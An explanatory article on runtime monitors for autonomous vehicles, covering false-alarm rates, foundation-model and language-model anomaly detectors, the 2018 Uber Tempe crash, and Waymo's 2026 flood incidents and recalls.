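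If a new familiar input comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only 50 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores, but it does not guarantee any level of detection. A monitor that produced random numbers would also meet the limit, but would detect only about 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

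The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new inputs would make no statistical difference. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, point out that this assumption fails for time series and for data whose distribution has shifted. If engineers calibrate a monitor on summer images, the low sun of November may raise the scores of thousands of harmless scenes and push the false alarm rate far above 5%. Recalibrating on November images would bring the rate back down, but the operator has to notice the change first.

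Successive frames from one journey contain much less information than the same number of frames from separate journeys. At ten frames a second, 999 successive frames cover only 100 seconds and may all show the same street. Lin and colleagues therefore took only one random sample from each recorded run when they calibrated the two conformal methods they compared with their own monitor.

Some teams also use unfamiliar examples to choose the threshold, which lets them balance missed detections against false alarms. The threshold then depends on the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought to include.

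### How rare events affect the alarms

One of the two figures researchers usually use to compare monitors is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but an operator can learn little from it about how a monitor performs at a particular threshold.

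The false alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is closer to what an operator needs. The tester sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measures the share of familiar inputs that it also flags. In some papers, FPR95 instead means the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

Neither figure reflects how rare dangerous inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and in driving the imbalance is extreme. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor checks 10 frames a second, detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour and detect a dangerous frame about once every three hours.

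The monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour. On average, 0.36 of them are dangerous, and it detects 0.34, or about one every three hours. It also flags 5% of the harmless frames, which is 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Only about one alarm in 5,300 is true. A remote assistant who received every alarm would soon stop paying attention.

For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.00095%, or one false alarm in 105,000 harmless frames. That is more than 5,000 times lower than 5%. Few research datasets contain enough images to measure a rate that low. By the rule of three, a monitor would have to check about 315,000 independent harmless frames without a false alarm to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence.

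### Combining evidence from successive frames

A monitor can wait for several suspicious frames before it raises an alarm. If it requires five in a row, and false alarms in successive frames are independent, the chance that any given five frames are all false alarms is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. The car would have one false alarm about every 90 hours. The chance of detecting a danger would fall from 95% with one frame to 77% with five, and the alarm would come about half a second later.

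The frames are not independent, however. A strange reflection that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 1,800 flagged frames then come in about 180 runs an hour, averaging ten frames each. About 66% of these runs last at least five frames, so the car still has 118 false alarms an hour. Pooling removes a third of the separate alarms, but would remove nearly all of them if the frames were independent.

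Missed detections are also correlated across frames. If the monitor misses a dark object against dark tarmac, more frames of the same view will not help much, although the view may improve as the car gets closer.

More careful methods combine the scores themselves. Hodge and colleagues describe one by Kaur and co-workers that makes several predictions on sliding windows of data and merges them with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine the results of statistical tests. The usual form of Fisher's method requires the tests to be independent, so engineers have to calibrate the combined score on whole sequences from separate journeys. Longer windows suit gradual changes, such as fog or a lens getting dirty, but are much less useful for sudden events, such as a mattress falling off the lorry in front.

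### Monitors built on vision foundation models

Recent research has improved the features used to measure unfamiliarity by taking them from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge, varied image collections, often for no single task. These features should distinguish many things that a driving dataset does not contain.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four such models as the basis for a monitor. They computed features of the training images in Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes, and fitted several density models to those features. Other Cityscapes images served as familiar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs included images of real obstacles on roads, street scenes with objects inserted by software, and scenes in various kinds of bad weather.

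The best monitor combined the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, with a normalizing flow. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images each monitor missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. Lower is better, and random guessing would miss 95%.

| Monitor | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain on the lens |
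|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Nearest neighbour | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Ordinary image network with flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Grounding DINO with flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

GradNorm, a score based on the gradients that would adjust the network during training, did well on fog and rain, which change the whole image, but poorly on inserted objects. The ordinary image network had the same type of architecture as the Grounding DINO encoder but was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so the gap between the last two rows suggests that broader training helps. The density model also matters, since replacing the flow with average similarity to the training images raised Grounding DINO's miss rate on real obstacles from 16% to 47%.

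The comparison puts the energy and nearest-neighbour scores at somewhat of a disadvantage. Researchers developed them mainly for classifiers that give one label to a whole image, but here the scores ran inside a smaller network that labels every pixel. Their poor results show that methods that work well on standard image collections may not work well on street scenes.

Even the best monitor missed 36% of images with light synthetic fog and 35% of images with real rain, although it detected nearly all the images with simulated drops on the lens. In a preprint of the same work, Keser and colleagues report almost perfect detection of Indian street scenes and of obstacles on unfamiliar roads. Those images come from other datasets, recorded with different cameras in different places, so a monitor could detect many of them from differences that don't matter for driving.

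To test whether the score predicts mistakes, the team ran three pixel-labelling networks on the Indian images and discarded the least familiar images. For one of the networks, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions was 43.6% on all images, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The score is therefore related to errors, but a moving car cannot discard three-quarters of its images to gain about six percentage points of overlap.

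### A comparison on aircraft landing

A study of aircraft landing measured more directly whether monitors reject the inputs that cause errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. The training set had 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They then compared three monitors:

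- An operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the approved approach path.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training data.
- A model-error monitor examined the detector's internal features. It recorded the ranges that these features took when the detector was right, and rejected any detection outside them.

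Under one classification scheme, the term out-of-distribution applies only to monitors that use the input alone. The scheme treats softmax confidence, energy and distances in the model's own features as model-error monitors, which testers should judge by how many errors they catch.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. Every figure in the table is a share of all test images. The "errors caught at random" column gives the calculated result for a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

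| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors caught at random | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| Model errors | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% |

On these images, the unfamiliar-input monitor was barely better than chance, while the model-error monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. Together they caught nearly half the errors, which Dario and colleagues cite in stressing that the monitors complement one another. The researchers also conclude, however, that the monitors reject too many good results for use in a safety-critical system.

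The 19.1% rejection rate also shows what happens when exchangeability fails. The paper gives 1% as an example of the cut-off for each property. Even with 1% cut off at both ends of all four ranges, the monitor should reject no more than about 8% of images like those in training. The actual rate was more than twice that because the test set included new runways and some images from outside the approved approach path.

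The result changed when the researchers corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected every image. The model-error monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images, probably because the noise also disrupted the internal features it relied on. The researchers recommend checking the input first, then using the model-error monitor on the images that pass.

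The input check also failed in some conditions. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of images, apparently because the blur did not change the four properties enough. In the thickest fog, the detector was right on 70.7% of images, but the monitor rejected 94% of those correct results.

### Unfamiliar inputs that are safe

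The fog result illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily dangerous. A model can handle many inputs it has never seen and fail on inputs like those in its training data. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat the accuracy of an unfamiliar-input detector as a measure of safety. They add that even a system that is right 99% of the time can be hazardous because of the remaining 1%.

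Lin and colleagues show this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They trained a small neural network to push the cart left or right, then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Many of these changes made the motion very unlike anything in training, yet the pole stayed up. On average, the network coped with changes in the pole's mass but did worse as gravity increased. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would have raised alarms in both cases.

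One proposed monitor predicts the safety violation itself. It uses the vehicle's last five positions to predict the next five, then subtracts a required safety distance from the smallest predicted gap to any obstacle. If the resulting margin is negative, the monitor predicts a violation. Because the prediction may overestimate the margin, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the margin is smaller than an allowance *C*, which it sets from its recent errors.

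Ordinary conformal calibration would not work here, because conditions change and successive positions depend on each other. The monitor therefore uses an adaptive version. It starts with a target error rate *δ* of 10% and keeps a working rate *δ*ₜ, which it updates at every step:

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is 1 if the allowance turned out to be too small and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is 0.005. Each failure lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and each success raises the rate by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a failure, whatever the conditions.

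This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it applies only to the long-run average error rate. The bound ensures that this average is within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,100 steps, or half an hour at ten steps a second. Errors can cluster within that time, most likely when conditions change suddenly. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. A vehicle can check a predicted position half a second later, but it has no similar way to find out whether the last image was unfamiliar.

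The team tested the monitor on a simulated model racing car that steered through a corridor using 21 laser measurements. With five measurements missing, plain prediction identified 48% of the violations in advance, and the adaptive allowance raised this to 56%. After the team retrained the predictor on runs recorded under the same fault, 94% of violations were identified in advance, and 76% of the alarms were correct. In a second simulation, the driving software was trained with one other car on the track and tested with up to five. The adaptive allowance raised the share of violations identified in advance from 82% to 97% without retraining, but the share of correct alarms fell from 71% to 54%.

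These alarms are far more precise than those in the base-rate example, partly because crashes were much more common in the simulations than on real roads. The 94% also applies to a fault the predictor had already encountered, so the 56% is the fairer figure for a first encounter.

The method's most important limit is its assumption that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the vehicle's state and the position of every obstacle. A driverless taxi gets its list of obstacles from perception software, where many unfamiliar inputs cause errors. If that software fails to detect a person in the road, the monitor will predict a clear path. An operator would still need a separate check on the images, even though such checks produce false alarms.

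## Recognising a strange situation made of ordinary parts

The scores described so far often fail when every object in a scene is familiar and only the combination is odd. Tesla's driver-assistance software has disengaged because a lorry was carrying traffic lights, and has braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues call such a scene a semantic anomaly in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023).

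In both cases the perception software was arguably right, because the lorry did carry traffic lights and the billboard did show a stop sign. Common driving datasets do not separate working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore, so training on them gives a network no basis for assigning high uncertainty to such scenes. To measure the effect, Elhafsi and colleagues staged 50 anomalies in a driving simulator. Mahalanobis distance flagged 10 of the 15 strange objects, such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane, but only 5 of the 16 pictures of stop signs. SCOD, a method that estimates the uncertainty of a network's output, flagged 2 of those 16.

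A monitor for these scenes needs information that the image features lack, which can come from physics, maps and models trained on text.

### Comparing sensors, maps and successive moments

Real traffic lights don't move. If the software tracks one travelling along the road at 50 mph, or the map shows no junction there, the interpretation is wrong even though each frame looks normal. A monitor can similarly check whether an object keeps the same label over time, whether the camera, lidar and radar data on it are consistent, and whether its movement is plausible for an object with that label. None of these checks requires examples of the strange scene. Elhafsi and colleagues cite earlier work in which comparisons between sensors and over time revealed perception errors.

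However, a mismatch with the map does not show what the car should do. A road worker's stop sign is also missing from the map, and the car has to obey it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report includes the software's record of the last seconds, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

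| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
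| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions because it treated them as belonging to a different object. After most label changes, it therefore treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a car or cyclist would. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car.

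The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it was designed to assign no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could have predicted the crossing from her speed only if its label for her had stayed the same.

Several consistency checks could have detected the problem. The radar and lidar labels disagreed 5.2 seconds before impact, although brief disagreements are probably too common to justify braking. Repeated label changes are stronger evidence. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an object changed label three times in two seconds while its position remained continuous would have fired about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 235 feet away. The car needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's limits for non-emergency braking. The NTSB's record of a single crash cannot show how often such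 a rule would fire in ordinary traffic.

A tracker that kept her past positions when her label changed could have predicted the collision. She covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace, and a straight line through her positions leads into the car's lane. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is the company's own reconstruction, but it fits the timeline, since the lidar had followed her for about a second by then.

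The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the safety driver to intervene, but the driver was looking down and had been streaming a television show. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Volvo built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming the braking system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

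### Judging a scene with a language model

Consistency checks help little when the sensors agree and the difficulty is working out what an object means. A fire hose full of water, lying across a lane, looks the same from one frame to the next. The car should stop and wait for someone to wave it through, but if its software classes the hose as flat debris, it may drive over it. Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, encode much of the general knowledge needed to distinguish a hose in use from debris.

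Elhafsi and colleagues built one of the first monitors of this type. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard". The monitor inserted the list into a fixed prompt and sent it to text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt explained the task and gave a worked example, in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that a car might mistake for a green light. For each object, the model had to answer four questions:

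1. Is this common to see while driving?
2. Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model then classified each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

This monitor detected 92% of the staged anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. Mahalanobis distance detected 48% with almost the same false alarm rate. A single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection, so a monitor that flagged 22% of observations at random would catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Mahalanobis distance was scored the same way, so the language model's lead over it is convincing, but the 92% probably overstates how reliably the model recognised each scene.

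Most of the mistakes came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model detected all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. The model's reasoning was sometimes fragile too, as listing the same objects in a different order reversed its answer in two of its mistakes.

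### Fast detection followed by slow reasoning

Language models that reason at length are slow, which matters in a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the work into two stages. The fast stage converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and raises an alarm if the embedding is too unlike those stored from normal scenes.

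An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a larger language model decides whether the vehicle should carry on or begin one of several prepared recovery manoeuvres. While the vehicle waits for the decision, its planner makes only movements that keep those manoeuvres possible. In practice, the vehicle usually slows down.

On a small onboard computer, the object detector and a small embedding model together processed about 19 scenes a second. GPT-4, which the computer reached over the internet, took 18.9 seconds on average to reason about a scene. A car at 30 mph travels about 830 feet in that time.

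The team tested the planner in 500 simulated drone flights. It always reached the recovery area chosen by the language model, while a planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of flights. But the simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, and GPT-4 took far longer on the real hardware. The mathematical guarantee depends on the answer arriving by the assumed deadline. It covers only whether the vehicle reaches the chosen area, so the vehicle could still go to the wrong place if the model chose badly.

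The fast stage has to balance speed and accuracy. At a 5% false alarm rate, the small embedding model detected 69% of anomalies in simulated driving scenes. A larger one detected 95% but took about a third of a second per scene. Both results relied on correct object lists from the simulator.

The team also tried CLIP, a model that can produce embeddings directly from images. It detected 86% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate. That rate rose to 57% when the stored normal scenes came only from other routes, because CLIP reacted to harmless differences in appearance. A taxi fleet expanding into new streets would have the same problem.

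### Newer monitors from 2025 and 2026

Doing the slow reasoning in advance can reduce the delay. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to look for possible stopping places while the vehicle is operating normally. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a monitor raises an alarm, the software compares short descriptions of nearby areas with this list and plans a route that avoids the dangerous ones. The software can distinguish a ladder from a person standing on a ladder, even if the stored data contain no accident of that kind.

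The best version averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe cases on written descriptions of vehicle scenes, compared with 86% for the best reasoning model answering on the spot. The same embedding model scored only 66% on data from a walking robot, where a different one reached 90%, so engineers would have to test embedding models for each vehicle and setting. The method could also miss a danger unlike anything on the list.

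To try to make vision-language models more accurate, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, have a model describe the road, the signs and other infrastructure, the moving objects and the weather separately, then use those descriptions to judge the image. This takes five queries per image, so they used the method to label real driving images and trained a smaller model to give the verdict in one step. People corrected many of the labels. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the time per verdict from about 25 seconds to half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

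Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge the car's action instead of the scene, which addresses the objection that unfamiliar scenes are often safe. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign without braking. Their model predicts from a short video clip whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compares that prediction with what the car did.

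| Monitor | Test material | Problems detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues | Real driving images, half of them anomalous | 91% | About 3% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Video from UK hazard perception practice tests | 77% | 47% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Computer-generated driving video | 77% | 12% |

The tests are too different for a direct ranking. The first result is the strongest and comes from real images, but half of the test images were anomalous. If one scene in 10,000 were anomalous, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 350 false alarms for every correct one. The training and test images also came from the same collection, and Adejumo and colleagues show why this can inflate a model's measured accuracy. After extra training, their model was 94% accurate on new versions of scenarios it had trained on, but only about 74% on scenarios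 the team had left out of training.

Runwal and colleagues report that their monitor meets its target of 80% correct alarms on still images from a road-damage test, but 79% of those images showed damage. On video, only 38% of its alarms were correct. A smaller, four-bit version of the model performed acceptably on still images but detected just 11% of hazards on video. The researchers conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

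In the work on judging actions, the monitor was worst at catching the most dangerous errors. In one version of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for an advertisement, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. The typical verdict took 47 seconds on a data-centre processor, and one in ten took more than 110 seconds. That is fast enough for reviewing recorded drives but too slow for stopping a car. *LSRE* (2025), which proposes a faster way to check driving rules, also says that vision-language models offer no strict guarantee of response time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that a monitor's diagnosis time may cause the collision it is meant to prevent.

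### Driving models that explain their plans

Some developers put the reasoning inside the driving model. Vision-language-action models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, turn camera images and text into a planned path and can also write out their reasoning. Waymo's research model EMMA adapts a general vision-language model to driving. In principle, such a model can use its general knowledge of fire hoses to change the plan at once, without a separate monitor to interrupt it.

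Waymo has also released a dataset of rare driving scenes for testing end-to-end models. A model's score depends on how well its planned path matches paths that human raters preferred. The recorded traffic cannot react to the plan, so a good score does not show that the car would recover from an early mistake.

The written reasoning can also be misleading. A model might write that it will stop for a hose and then plan a path across it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a runtime monitor in which a second model scores whether the reasoning and the path agree. The most effective version also gave the second model the path's position relative to the lanes. But the reasoning and the path can agree and both be wrong. If the driving model mistakes a billboard for a real stop sign, it may write that it is stopping for a sign and then stop, and the monitor will not detect the error.

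A model can also give a poor explanation for a correct verdict. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives examples from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. GPT-4o flagged a vehicle carrying a traffic light, but its explanation was that the vehicle was out of line. It classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal, with the explanation that the sign was a useful safety reminder. Testers who count only the verdicts would score the first answer as a success. Deliberately placed text can also mislead these models.

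Learned driving models may also fail for reasons that a description of the scene would not reveal. Elhafsi and colleagues tested their language-model monitor on a simulated robot arm that had learned to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added objects that resembled the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The monitor raised an alarm in 83% of the trials where the arm failed, but also in 90% of those where it succeeded, so the alarms did not help predict failure. The arm failed in about 30% of trials even without an added object, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table.

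The same study found that language models and older scores detect different problems. When the car's object detector made a mistake in an ordinary scene, the language model raised an alarm 9% of the time, compared with 80% for SCOD, one of the older scores, at a similar false alarm rate. An operator therefore has good reason to use both.

Combining checks helps most when they fail in different situations. If a driving model and its monitor each miss 10% of strange objects, and their errors are independent, only 1% of those objects will get past both. If both rely on the same camera and perception software, that share could be close to 10%. A driving model that checks its own reasoning is especially prone to this problem, because one misreading can affect both the plan and the explanation. Separate sensors offer more protection than a second check of the same image. Volvo's emergency braking,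 for instance, used its own radar and camera and did not depend on the labels that kept changing in Uber's software.

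## Keeping the system within its approved conditions

An operator can avoid many unfamiliar inputs by keeping its vehicles away from the places and weather that produce them. The operational design domain (ODD) sets those limits, and the operator must constantly measure conditions to enforce it. Much of this information comes from sources outside the vehicle, such as rain gauges or reports from other cars, so it can offer some protection even when the cameras or the driving model is wrong. The information helps much less when conditions change faster than it arrives, as Waymo found during a series of floods in 2026.

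### Writing limits that software can check

Software cannot test for "good weather", so engineers have to define the limits with measurable quantities. The international standard ISO 34503 gives them a common vocabulary for roads, weather and traffic, but the developer has to choose the values. Operators rarely publish their exact thresholds, so the limits in this table are invented.

| Condition | Example limit | What measures it | Main weakness |
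|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped streets with speed limits up to 45 mph | Map and satellite position | The street may have changed since the survey |
| Rain | Under 10 mm an hour | Weather radar, rain gauges, the car's own rain sensor | Rainfall can differ greatly between neighbourhoods |
| Visibility | At least 300 feet | Cameras, lidar, roadside sensors | A camera with a poor view may misjudge how poor it is |
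| Standing water | None across the lane | Cameras, lidar, road-closure notices, reports from other cars | The surface gives little clue to the depth |
| Map validity | No unresolved mismatch on the route | Comparison of the map with what passing cars detect | A car has to get there first |

Some limits follow from physics. A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking rate *a*, it needs a distance of

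*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

With a half-second reaction and firm braking of 13 feet per second squared, a car needs about 160 feet to stop from 40 mph and about 400 feet from 65 mph. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the distance from 40 mph rises to about 290 feet. Visibility of 200 feet would therefore be enough at 40 mph on a dry road but not on a wet one. An ODD that sets separate limits for rain, speed and visibility could allow a dangerous combination of the three even when each is within its limit.

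The operator also has to act before conditions reach the limit. Routing software can leave out unapproved roads, but weather can change during a trip. Suppose the rain limit is 10 mm an hour, the rain is strengthening by 0.5 mm an hour every minute, and trips last up to 12 minutes. The operator has to stop accepting passengers when the rain reaches 4 mm an hour so that every car can finish its trip in time. It also needs a lower threshold for resuming service, or the service will switch on and off when the rain hovers around the stopping threshold. A car still on the road when conditions pass the limit has to use its fallback.

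### Familiar but not approved, approved but unfamiliar

The ODD check and the unfamiliar-input check catch different things. Since California's freeway ban, a dry Los Angeles freeway at noon has been outside the ODD for Waymo's cars, although it looks like many freeways the cars had already driven.

A burst water main can flood a street on a sunny day. The street is on the approved map and the weather service reports no rain, but the car encounters flooding under a clear sky, a combination its training data may not contain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Waymo did not answer a question about how its cars would respond to such a flood.

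Nor does staying within the ODD mean that the model will be right, as the aircraft landing study by Dario and colleagues showed.

### The San Antonio flood and the recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the city on April 4, according to Traffic Technology Today.

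Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The car had already detected the danger, so a better score for unfamiliar inputs would not have fixed this defect. The filing gives no cause, but engineers may have preferred the car to slow down because most water on a road is shallow and a sudden stop on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

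Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall covering 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo had already applied the restrictions to all the cars, and because it owned them, it had no other owners to notify.

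Waymo took hours to change where its cars may drive, but much longer to change how they respond to water. It described the restrictions as an interim remedy and said the final one was still in development. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The interim remedy made a car less likely to meet deep water on a fast road. As the filing describes it, however, the remedy did not change what the car would do if it did, so its success depended on the weather information arriving before the flood.

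### Rain that came before the warnings

On May 20, a Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The rain was also very local. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* reports that one weather station measured 4.27 inches in two hours. A general figure for the city was a little over 2 inches, so an operator using it would have badly underestimated the rain in the worst-hit district.

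One passenger said her taxi got past one pool of water, then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected (The Washington Times, 2026). She told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the car had first got stuck while trying to pull over in a flooded church car park. Her account suggests that the faulty response to water could still occur, although a passenger cannot know what the software had detected.

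Waymo paused its Atlanta service for a week after a flash flood, although only one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). On May 22 Waymo also stopped service in Austin, Dallas and Houston because of a forecast. Its San Antonio passenger service had been closed since April, which The Washington Times (2026) called the company's longest shutdown.

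Waymo paused freeway trips to improve how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that a software remedy for construction zones had reached every driverless car by June 29.

Two news reports do not establish whether Waymo has completed the final remedy for the flood recall. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) refers to a software update before the Atlanta flood, but the filing describes only weather controls and map changes at that stage. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned the tighter weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software safeguards.

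### San Francisco in November 2026

Waymo had several hours' notice of the storm that reached San Francisco on November 18. The company monitored the forecast, contacted the city's emergency managers and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Some cars still got stuck, and Waymo suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. The mayor counted at least five stranded cars. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before Waymo's remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane.

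At least one taxi did stop for the water spouting from manholes, but it blocked one of the only passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Another car stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

The Oak Street car avoided the mistake made in San Antonio, but it caused a traffic jam during an emergency. Its stop is weak evidence that Waymo had fixed the defect, because the defect concerned faster roads. The car would have done better to turn round earlier or take the open lane, but a rule that only forbids driving into water would not make it do either.

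The storm also shows why rainfall is a poor substitute for measuring water on the street. Downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches over the whole day, a little over half of what the Atlanta station recorded in two hours. The streets still flooded because the drains could not carry the water away. An operator that set its rain limit from the Atlanta flood would probably have kept its cars running in San Francisco.

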